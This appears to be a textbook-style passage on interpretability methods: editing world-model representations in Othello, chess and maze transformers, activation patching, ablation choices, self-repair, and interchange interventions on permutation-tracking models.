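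In the example, N is 3. A network whose top three moves are C4, E6 and B7 scores 0, and one whose top three are C4, E6 and D7 scores 2.

The baseline is the *null intervention*, in which researchers leave the network unedited and score its original predictions against the altered board. In the example this would usually give 2 errors, because the unedited network is unlikely to rank B7 third. The baseline is necessary because most edits affect few moves. In Li and colleagues' tests, the set of legal moves changed by only 2.12 squares on average, and the null intervention averaged 2.68 errors. Even an edit that left only one error per case would have removed less than two-thirds of the baseline error.

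### Following the probe's gradient

Li and colleagues had decoded the board with two-layer probes, which do not supply a single direction for "black on C6". They therefore searched for a suitable change to each activation by gradient descent. This is how one trains a probe, except that the probe's weights now stay fixed and the activation changes:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the cross-entropy between the probe's output for the chosen tile and the tile's desired contents, and α is the step size. Each step moves the activation's 512 numbers slightly in the direction that reduces L fastest. After several steps, the probe decodes the new colour.

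They made this change only at the position of the latest move, where the network predicts the next one. They ran the network up to a chosen layer and edited the activation there. The next layer then computed its output from the edited activation, and they edited that output too. They did the same at each later layer, up to and including the last.

The repetition is necessary because later layers undo a single edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but the probe at the next layer decoded the original colour again. The edit remains in the residual stream, since each layer only adds to it, but the next layer's attention heads also bring in information from earlier positions, whose activations fit the original board, and this can outweigh the edit. Further edits at later layers stopped the original colour from returning. Nanda and colleagues also found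 that an edit must cover enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers survives in the residual stream, or that the network shows *self-repair*, in which later components compensate for a change to earlier ones.

Editing five layers, starting at layer 4, gave the best results. Li and colleagues explain that the first few layers do not yet represent the board reliably, so editing them is risky. If the edits start too late, the probe decodes the new board, but too few layers remain to turn it into new predictions.

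A single activation encodes all 64 tiles, so an edit to one tile might disturb others. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changes to the other decoded tiles. Across nine penalty weights, the average error ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with no clear trend. The same set-up without the penalty had an average error of 0.22.

### Adding a fixed direction

The mine/yours/empty probes of Nanda and colleagues are linear, so they provide one direction for each possible content of each tile. This makes editing much simpler. In the example, White is about to move and C6 holds a white disc, so the tile is "mine". To change its colour, one adds the "yours" direction w for C6 to the residual stream at every layer:

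x′ = x + αw

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which Li and colleagues had not tried. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 test cases.

| Edit | Null intervention | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Because each misplaced move counts as two errors, 0.10 errors per case means about one misplaced move per 20 cases, compared with about 27 per 20 cases without an edit. For erased discs, vector addition misplaces about one move per 100 cases.

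Vector addition does slightly better than gradient edits, even though it has much less freedom. Gradient descent can change each activation differently, including in odd ways that affect little besides the probe. Vector addition uses the same direction for "yours on C6" in every game, fixed before the test, so its success is better evidence that the later layers respond to that direction.

Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test on the directions for "flipped by the latest move". When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just flipped, the error fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The improvement was smaller than for edits to the board itself, but it shows that this information also affects the predictions.

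In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) repeated the vector-addition test on Othello-GPT with 1,000 new cases. They counted a move as predicted if its probability exceeded 1%, and kept only cases in which the edit should change the legal moves. Errors were close to zero, even when they added several directions together to edit several tiles at once.

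### Boards that no game can reach

In half of Li and colleagues' 2,000 test cases, no legal game can produce the altered board. The C6 example would be one of these, because only two legal games fill C5, C6 and D6, and C6 ends up white in both. Gradient edits reduced the average error from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable boards, and from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable ones.

Testing on unreachable boards rules out a simpler explanation of the result. If a sequence of moves leads to the altered board, the edit might only make the activation resemble the one the network computes for that sequence, and the network could then predict the right moves from what it had learned about similar games. No sequence of moves leads to an unreachable board, so the network has to compute the legal moves from the edited contents of the tiles. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) regards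 success on unreachable boards as strong evidence that the network uses an internal stand-in for the board.

The model could still be using local rules, because a rule that links the contents of three neighbouring tiles to a legal next move works the same way whether or not the rest of the board could occur in a game.

Li and colleagues also tested which tiles a single prediction depends on by editing each tile in turn and recording how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the largest falls came from the tiles that made the move legal. When a move would flip several discs in a row, only the one next to the new disc mattered. This follows from the rules, since changing the colour of a disc further along only shortens the line and leaves the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered as well, as one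 would expect if it had learned to predict good moves and not just legal ones.

### Boards that the network does not use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time to find where a network uses its internal board. At a point in a game, they picked two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on B, then changed one layer's activation so that the decoded board matched the board after A. If the network uses the board at that layer, its logits should then resemble those it produces after A. They measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of logits, averaged it over 50 games, and compared it with the similarity without an edit.

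In an eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predictions, although the linear probes were near their peak accuracy there. By those layers, the network had presumably already used the board state to predict the moves.

Hazineh and colleagues then trained smaller networks. Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could decode the board state from it about as well as from the first layer of a larger network. But editing the board state in one-layer networks did not produce the expected predictions. Editing it in a four-layer network with one head had much the same effect as in the eight-layer network.

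The one-layer result does not quite establish that those networks make no use of the board. The layer's output goes straight to the matrix that produces the logits. That matrix only computes weighted sums, which cannot check the combinations of tiles that determine whether a move is legal. Editing that output therefore resembles editing the last layer of a deep network, which also fails. The layer's MLP might still use board information from the attention heads, and testing this would require an edit between the heads and the MLP.

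The same problem affects a recent result on chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games and used linear probes to decode the board from the final layer. They calculated the gradients of the probe's error and the network's prediction error with respect to the activation, but did not edit the board. The two gradients were almost perpendicular in every network, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.034, which corresponds to u·w being close to zero in the equations above.

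Balogh and Jelasity also steered games towards positions in which the probe misread the board. If a network had relied on the decoded board, most of its illegal moves should have been legal on the misread board. In networks trained solely to predict the next token, using the three largest training sets, only 14% to 19% of illegal moves were. They conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their networks. But their probes examined only the final layer, and the networks may have used the board in earlier layers.

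### Deleting chess pieces and changing playing strength

Edits to earlier layers do change the predictions of a chess network. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each token was one character of the written game. The use of human games matters because the successful Othello edits were all on networks trained on random games, and Karvonen reports that the same techniques had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games.

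In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square, such as "my pawn on C2", from the residual stream at several layers. Karvonen then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. The table gives the percentage of legal moves.

| Network | Board used for checking | No edit | After the edit |
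|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Piece deleted | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| 16 layers | Original | 99.9% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | Piece deleted | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| 8 layers | Original | 99.8% | 81.8% |

The rise from about 41% to 92% is not fully conclusive. Most of the illegal moves made without an edit are attempts to move the deleted piece, so an edit could score well just by stopping the network from moving that piece. The results on the original board are better evidence. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer network's moves are illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% are illegal on the altered one. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore be legal only if the piece is gone, such as moving a queen to the square where the pawn stood. The unedited network makes almost no such moves, so the edited network must be responding to the empty square as well as no longer moving the missing piece.

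When Karvonen decoded the board again after deleting the pawn on C2, the other pawns had also become less distinct, so the edit was not perfectly selective.

Karvonen also edited the network's estimate of the players' skill, which is not part of the board state but helps in predicting human moves. Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and from 2,000 between weak ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a "skill vector". Adding this vector should make the network predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker ones. The table shows the 16-layer network's win rate over 5,000 games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

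| Starting position | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The fall in the win rate is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage makes a network play worse. Karvonen did check that more than 98% of moves remained legal. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is stronger evidence, because damage would not raise the win rate. Karvonen attributes the low starting rate to the 20 random moves, which look like the work of weak players and so lead the network to predict weak moves. In support of this, a probe for skill classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

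### Opening and closing paths in a maze

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tests edits on two six-layer transformers that solve mazes. The input lists the connections between neighbouring cells, separated by semicolons, followed by the start and the target. The network outputs the path one cell at a time. One network, nicknamed Stan, learned a separate vector for each position in the input. The other, Terry, used rotary embeddings, which build relative position into the attention calculation. Stan solved 96.6% of test mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

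Earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes had failed. Spies and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders*, which rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They looked for features that predicted whether a given connection was present. Terry had one feature for each connection, but Stan had two, one specific to the connection and one active for connections in general. A single probe direction would have altered both features, which may explain the earlier failures.

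Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They tried 200 examples for each connection and counted an edit as successful if the network's path fit the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them. With Stan, adding worked 35% of the time and removing never worked.

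Stan failed on removals mostly because it could not solve mazes with more connections than it had seen in training, so it already failed on the unedited inputs, which contained the extra connection to remove. When Spies and colleagues instead switched on an extra connection internally, Stan could sometimes use it, even though it failed when the same connection appeared in the input. Its trouble with larger mazes therefore came at least partly from handling longer inputs rather than from using the extra connection.

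Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible reason is that the tokens for a removed connection remain in the input, where later layers can use them. The difference does not carry over to Othello, where erasing a disc worked even better than flipping one.

### Choosing the direction, strength and layers

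A probe's weights are not always the best direction for an edit. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ = f + n and x₂ = n, where f is the fact of interest and n is something unrelated. The best linear probe computes x₁ − x₂, which equals f, so its direction is (1, −1). But increasing f by 1 changes only x₁, so the correct edit is (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction would also lower x₂ and disturb whatever depends on n. This may be why deleting one pawn blurred the others.

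The difference between the average activations of two classes would give (1, 0) in this example, provided that f and n are independent. In general, if both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ and roughly normal distributions, the best linear classifier has the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. The two directions are the same when the activation's numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally.

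Karvonen compared the two methods for the skill vector, class means and the probe's weights. Class means raised the win rate on randomised boards more, to 43.2% against 42.2% for the 16-layer network and 31.3% against 24.7% for the 8-layer one. Karvonen says that class means were better in all the skill tests, but by the reported win rates the probe's weights were better at lowering skill, bringing the 16-layer network down to 7.9% compared with 11.9% for class means.

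The strength of an edit also matters. A weak edit may leave the old fact in place, while Karvonen found that too strong a skill edit made the network output illegal moves and random characters. One way to set the strength is to aim for a particular probe score t. If p is the probe's direction and the edit subtracts s times a vector v, the required strength is

s = (p·x − t) / (p·v)

In Karvonen's tests this worked slightly less well than using the same strength every time. Searching for the best strength for each move raised the success rate from 92% with a fixed strength to about 98%. The higher figure is an upper bound because the search uses knowledge of which moves are legal. Lee and colleagues also tried many strengths for each test case, so their near-zero errors are not directly comparable with those from a fixed edit.

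The choice of layer had a much larger effect. Karvonen edited single layers of the 8-layer chess network and measured how often its moves were legal on the altered board. The last column compares each result with the 41.0% the network scored without an edit.

| Layer edited | Legal moves | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
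| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing either of the first two layers was worse than doing nothing, and editing the last layer made almost no difference. A researcher who tried only the last layer would have concluded that the network does not use its board. Editing four layers together gave 90.4%, only slightly better than editing the best single layer, but Karvonen notes that the success of a single-layer edit depends heavily on choosing the right layer.

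Editing many layers can also overdo the change, as Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) acknowledge of their own tests in *MetaOthello*. They trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games and edited all eight layers. In one variant, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. The probe directions for this variant and for ordinary Othello had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, yet editing the variant's boards with the ordinary Othello directions worked nearly as well as using the variant's own. A successful edit therefore does not identify the exact direction that the network uses.

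### Controls for disruption

An edit might change the output only because it disrupts the network. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layers. This control matters most when the measured outcome is vague, such as a lower win rate or any change in the top prediction. It matters less for the Othello edits, because a disrupted network would be very unlikely to choose nearly all the legal moves on a specified board.

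A random vector is also a fairly weak control. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04, so a random vector barely overlaps with anything the network uses. A stronger control is a direction fitted in the same way to another tile or component.

Chawla and colleagues also studied a variant of Othello that flips only the outermost discs in a trapped line, so the same moves can lead to different boards in the two games. They edited the activations of three model components along directions that distinguish the games, and measured the total probability assigned to moves that are legal in only one of them. Without an edit, 0.48 of that probability went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. The edits could raise this share to 0.68 or lower it to 0.01. As a control, they edited a different attention head along its own fitted direction, and the share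 did not change. The effect therefore depended on which components they edited, not just on adding a fitted vector.

### What a successful edit leaves open

Edits based on different descriptions of a representation can be equally successful. Lee and colleagues also tested a probe that builds the board from one vector for each square and one for each possible state of a square. Editing with this probe also gave near-zero errors, as did editing with a version that has separate vectors for rows and columns. They do not claim that Othello-GPT stores the board in either form, and the edits could not have shown whether it does.

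The Othello tests also stop after one prediction. They show that the network can find legal moves on an altered board, but not that it would update that board correctly after another move. They do not show how the network worked out the original board either.

Editing the board can change the network's predictions even if its ordinary predictions don't depend on the board, because a strong edit may work through a pathway that is normally idle. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, Othello-GPT often has the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network may have another way of finding the moves. Yet when they edited tiles in positions after move 30, the error still fell from 1.988 to 0.112, so the board can evidently change the predictions late in the game. To measure how much the network normally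 relies on the board, researchers have to remove the relevant information and see how much worse the predictions get.

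## Patching and ablating components

The edits to Othello-GPT's board act on the whole residual stream, so they do not show which attention heads, neurons or sequence positions carry the state in an ordinary run. Researchers can find out by patching in activations from another run or by ablating parts of the network. Neither method requires a probe, so researchers do not have to guess first how the network represents the state.

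Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on a simpler task than Othello, tracking the order of a row of objects through a series of rearrangements. Each input token is a permutation. The token 213 moves the first object to second place and the second to first, and leaves the third where it is. The token 132 swaps the last two. Applied to the row ABC, the sequence 213, 132 gives BAC and then BCA. The network has to output the state, which is the single permutation that leads directly to the final order. Here it is 312, because A ends up third, B first and C second.

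### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

In the *clean* run, an experimenter runs the network on the original input, 213, 132, and saves its activations. For the *corrupted* run, the experimenter changes the input so that the correct answer changes. For example, replacing the first token with 123, which moves nothing, changes the correct state from 312 to 132. The *patched* run uses the corrupted input again, but the experimenter replaces one activation, such as the residual stream at the first position after layer 3, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute their outputs as usual.

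The usual measure is the difference between the logits of the two answers, here the logit of 312 minus the logit of 132. The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the three runs give these logits:

| Run | Logit of 312 | Logit of 132 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Patched | 5 | 2 | 3 |

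The effect is (3 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.7, so patching this one activation closes 70% of the gap. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean behaviour scores 1. Repeating the test at every layer and position shows where the information about the first token lies at each stage.

The choice of measure affects which components appear important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally trust logit differences more than probabilities, because components add to logits. With two possible answers, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the first answer from 27% to 73% if the difference starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it starts at 4. Accuracy is cruder still, since a component may contribute much of the logit difference without ever changing the top prediction on its own.

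Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch can raise them without restoring anything. If a patch scrambles the network so that both logits end up at 2, the difference rises from −4 to 0 and the effect is 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the individual answers, which would expose this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends patching unrelated activations as a control.

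The components a patch can find depend on how the two inputs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a run on "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that handle the language. In the permutation task, components that behave the same for every first token will show no effect, even if the network needs them.

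Researchers usually patch the whole residual stream at one position first, then single heads, MLPs or neurons. Patching a component affects everything downstream of it. In *path patching*, the experimenter lets the change reach only one chosen later component, which shows whether two components interact directly or through a third.

### Restoring and damaging

The patch above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. The reverse patch inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call these *denoising* and *noising*, and stress that they are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

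If two heads, A and B, each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the network might output 1 when either head does, 1 only when both do, or the average of their outputs.

| Run | Either head suffices | Both necessary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clean, with A damaged | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

When either head suffices, damaging only A or only B has no effect because the other head still works, so an experimenter who damages one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. When both heads are necessary, restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so an experimenter who only restores heads, one at a time, would miss both. The two tests agree only in the third case.

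Othello's rules contain both structures. Trapping a disc requires both an opponent's disc and one of the player's own discs beyond it. But when a move traps discs along several lines, any one of those lines is enough to make the move legal.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the disagreement. They define the *interaction* between a component and the rest of the network as

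interaction = clean − restored − damaged + corrupted

where each word stands for the output of that run. The loss from damaging a component always equals the gain from restoring it plus this interaction. In the toy case the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either head suffices, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are necessary, and 0 for the average.

They also prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the change of input shifts the component's output, how much it shifts everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between the two runs. Similar inputs should therefore give small interactions, as they do in GPT-2. When the clean and corrupted sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two kinds of patching ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation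 of 0.996.

Agreement was much worse on a task with less similar inputs. GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", and the corrupted sentence contains three different names. The rank correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, restoring one head that copies the correct name to the output raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but damaging it lowered the difference by only 0.294. For heads that detect the repeated name, damaging had the larger effect. Restoring one of them did almost nothing, because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name to detect.

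Groups of heads interact too, so adding up the effects of single heads can mispredict the effect of damaging many. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the small model's 144 heads as responsible for this task. Damaging those 26 lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, while damaging all 144 lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are intact but push the output towards the wrong name when the 26 are damaged.

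A negative interaction does not show which other component a head overlaps with. Four of the heads that earlier work had called backups for the name-copying heads had negative interactions, as expected of backups. Yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that damaging three of these heads had about the same effect whether or not the name-copying heads were working. Another backup head had almost no interaction by itself, but the effect of damaging it grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name-copying heads were disabled. Finding such relationships requires damaging components together, and there are soon too many combinations to test them all.

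### Four kinds of ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with something that does not depend on the current input. The component can be as large as a layer or as small as one neuron in an Othello network or one frequency in a network that does modular addition. Unlike patching, ablation does not need a second input designed to differ from the first in one respect. The choice of replacement determines which question the experiment answers.

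| Replacement | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens without this component's output? | Zero may be far from any value the component normally has |
| Mean over many inputs | What happens if the component stops varying with the input? | The mean may be a value that never occurs |
| Value from a random input | What happens if the component carries information about a different input? | The false information may do damage of its own, and single draws are noisy |
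| Optimal constant | How well can the network do if the component carries no information about this input? | The constant is fitted to the test inputs and may be an unusual value |

Suppose a head in an Othello network outputs 9 along some direction when Black is to move and 11 when White is. Setting the output to zero removes the information about whose turn it is, but it also removes a steady contribution of about 10 that later layers may rely on. Replacing the output with its mean, 10, keeps that contribution, although the later layers have never received exactly 10. Replacing it with the output from a random position gives the wrong value about half the time, and the network may then predict moves for the wrong player. If every test position has White to move, the head always outputs 11, so mean, resampled and optimal ablation based on those positions would all show no effect, even if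 the network cannot choose a move without this head.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement does harm. *Deletion* removes information that the network needs. *Spoofing* inserts information that is false or that conflicts with the rest of the activations. To reduce spoofing, they search by gradient descent for the constant a* that keeps the network's output as close as possible to the original, on average over the test inputs:

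a* = argmin E[loss(output with the component set to a, original output)]

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of the constants it draws from. For the median component on the same name-completion task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing causes most of the damage that the older methods measure.

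Their measure is a good estimate of how well the network could perform without a component's information. It does not show how the network would behave if the component failed in an ordinary way, because it uses the most favourable failure. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching from a matched input in most situations, because it changes one fact and holds the others fixed. It also tends to keep activations closer to those of ordinary runs. Zero and mean values often fall outside the range of ordinary activations, an objection that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports from earlier work.

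### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen ablation can understate a component's importance, because later layers can compensate for the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They took 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a named person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Before and after each replacement, they measured every layer's *direct effect*, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted word.

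Removing an attention layer with a large direct effect often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the predicted word's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit might lower it by only 0.3. The model showed this redundancy even though it was trained without *dropout*, a method that switches off parts of the network at random during training and that had earlier been proposed as the cause.

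Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

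Part of the explanation has nothing to do with backup components. Before the network computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the vector's length. A head that supports the prediction usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter and S smaller. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that remains. With S′ for the factor after the ablation and ΔDE for the change in the head's direct effect, and with no other component responding,

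change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale hides almost two-fifths of the head's effect. At a ratio of 1.06, the logit would rise. Rushing and Nanda examined one head closely and found that zero ablation increased the ratio on every token they tested. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to layer normalisation, but consider this a rough figure because the measurements are so noisy. This role for layer normalisation also suggests that some self-repair is a side effect of the ablation and plays no part in the network's normal operation.

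In a search for the components that carry a board state, a large drop after ablation is informative, but a small drop is not good evidence that a component is irrelevant. Measuring the component's direct effect, restoring it in a corrupted run, or ablating several candidates at once also helps. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits, since a few components matter far more than the others and can usually still be found even when later layers restore much of what they contributed.

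### Swaps with a predicted result

Patching locates information, but a high score does not identify what that information is. To test a claim about what a component represents, researchers can propose an algorithm that the model might implement, copy the component's activation from one run into another, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*.

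Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 7, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two before adding the third. The experimenter picks a *base* input, (2, 3, 1), and a *source* input, (4, 6, 5).

| Run | Sum of the first two | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Source | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Base, with the source's first sum | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If some activation holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying it from the source run into the base run should produce the output 4. Neither input gives 4 by itself, so that output cannot come from copying the source's answer or leaving the base run unchanged. The experimenter repeats the swap for many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure how closely a network approximates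 an algorithm.

The score needs a baseline. When the intermediate value is the same in both inputs, the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing will pass. This happens in one pair out of seven if there are seven equally common values, and in half of pairs for a yes-or-no value, where an accuracy of 50% may be no better than that of a swap that does nothing.

Often no single neuron or head holds the intermediate value. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a set of directions that does. It trains a rotation of the activation space, swaps the first k of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. If P projects an activation onto those k directions, the patched activation is

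h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

For a single direction v of length one, this becomes the formula in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023):

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Everything orthogonal to v keeps its value from the base run. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's parameters, to make the outputs after swapping match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The experimenter then measures accuracy on new pairs.

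A probe is trained to decode a label, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that control the output in a particular way. A DAS result is therefore stronger evidence that a subspace can play the proposed role, but the search can also use any other route that produces the right output. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in language models that were inactive on all their test prompts, and DAS often succeeded by using those pathways.

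### Two ways of tracking a permutation

Li, Guo and Andreas used patching to compare whole procedures. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, one set for three objects and one for five, and trained language models to output the state after every token. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text. The five-object version matters more broadly because many other state-tracking problems, including evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into it.

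They worked out in advance what several procedures would look like from inside. A *sequential* procedure applies one permutation per layer. A *parallel* one finishes in a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the sequence. An *associative* one combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, relying on the fact that

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

The combined stretch of moves doubles in length at each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. Most of the intermediate results summarize what a stretch of moves does, rather than recording a state that the row of objects passes through. These summaries stay compact because two permutations in a row are always equivalent to a single permutation.

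The fourth procedure, *parity-associative*, first finds the parity of the final state, which rules out half of the possible states, and then uses an associative procedure to identify the correct one among the rest. A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps to produce. The final state is even if the sequence contains an even number of odd permutations, so the network only has to count them, in any order, to find the parity.

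To tell these procedures apart, Li, Guo and Andreas changed only the first permutation in a sequence. They then restored clean activations at one layer for a *prefix*, meaning every position from the first up to some point, to see how long the prefix must be to bring back the clean answer. The table gives the length that two of the procedures predict for a sequence of eight permutations.

| Procedure | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 7 |
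|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

In the associative case, the second position holds a₀a₁ after one layer, and the fourth holds a₀a₁a₂a₃ after two. Patching a shorter prefix no longer helps because the information has already moved to later positions. For the parallel procedure, the required prefix length jumps to the whole sequence at a fixed layer.

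The parity-associative procedure predicts two patterns, depending on whether the replacement changes the parity of the result. Replacing 213 with 321 at the start of the sequence keeps the parity the same, since both are odd, so the required prefix should double with each layer as before. Replacing 213 with 123, which is even, changes the parity. Once the early layers have passed the parity on to the last position, restoring a prefix can correct only the rest of the state. The patched network should then favour states that have the wrong parity but are otherwise right. Averaged over both kinds of replacement, the patching map should contain a middle region with about half of the full effect.

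If the model uses either associative procedure, the accuracy of a probe for the state should rise roughly exponentially with depth, because each layer completes sequences twice as long. A probe for parity should reach full accuracy before the state can be decoded only if the model uses the parity-associative procedure.

The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative patterns and the other the parity-associative patterns. Patching and probing always assigned a model to the same group, which is reassuring because the two methods fail in different ways. The parity-associative models appeared to finish computing parity at around layers 3 to 5. Restoring a prefix at a later layer gave predictions with the wrong parity, as the procedure implies. Ablation agreed with the patching results. Setting the activation at any single position to zero seriously harmed performance in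 the early layers, but in deeper layers the positions that mattered were increasingly far apart.

A further check of attention patterns showed that the parity-associative models had heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. For three objects, the clearest such head gave significantly more attention to odd permutations at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 3.3% for any head in the associative model.

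The absence of a sequential procedure was expected, because 12 layers are too few for it, just as eight are too few to replay a long game of Othello. The absence of the parallel procedure's pattern from every model is more informative, because such a procedure exists for three objects and would fit in a transformer.

The difference between the two groups also affected performance. Accuracy fell sharply once sequences exceeded a certain length, which was generally longer for associative models. Parity-associative models still predicted the state's parity correctly on sequences somewhat longer than those where they began to get the state itself wrong, whereas associative models began to get both wrong at the same length. These errors fit the patching and probing results for the two groups.

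Changing only the order of the training data could move a model from one group to the other. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative procedure, but training them first to predict only parity consistently led them to learn the parity-associative one.

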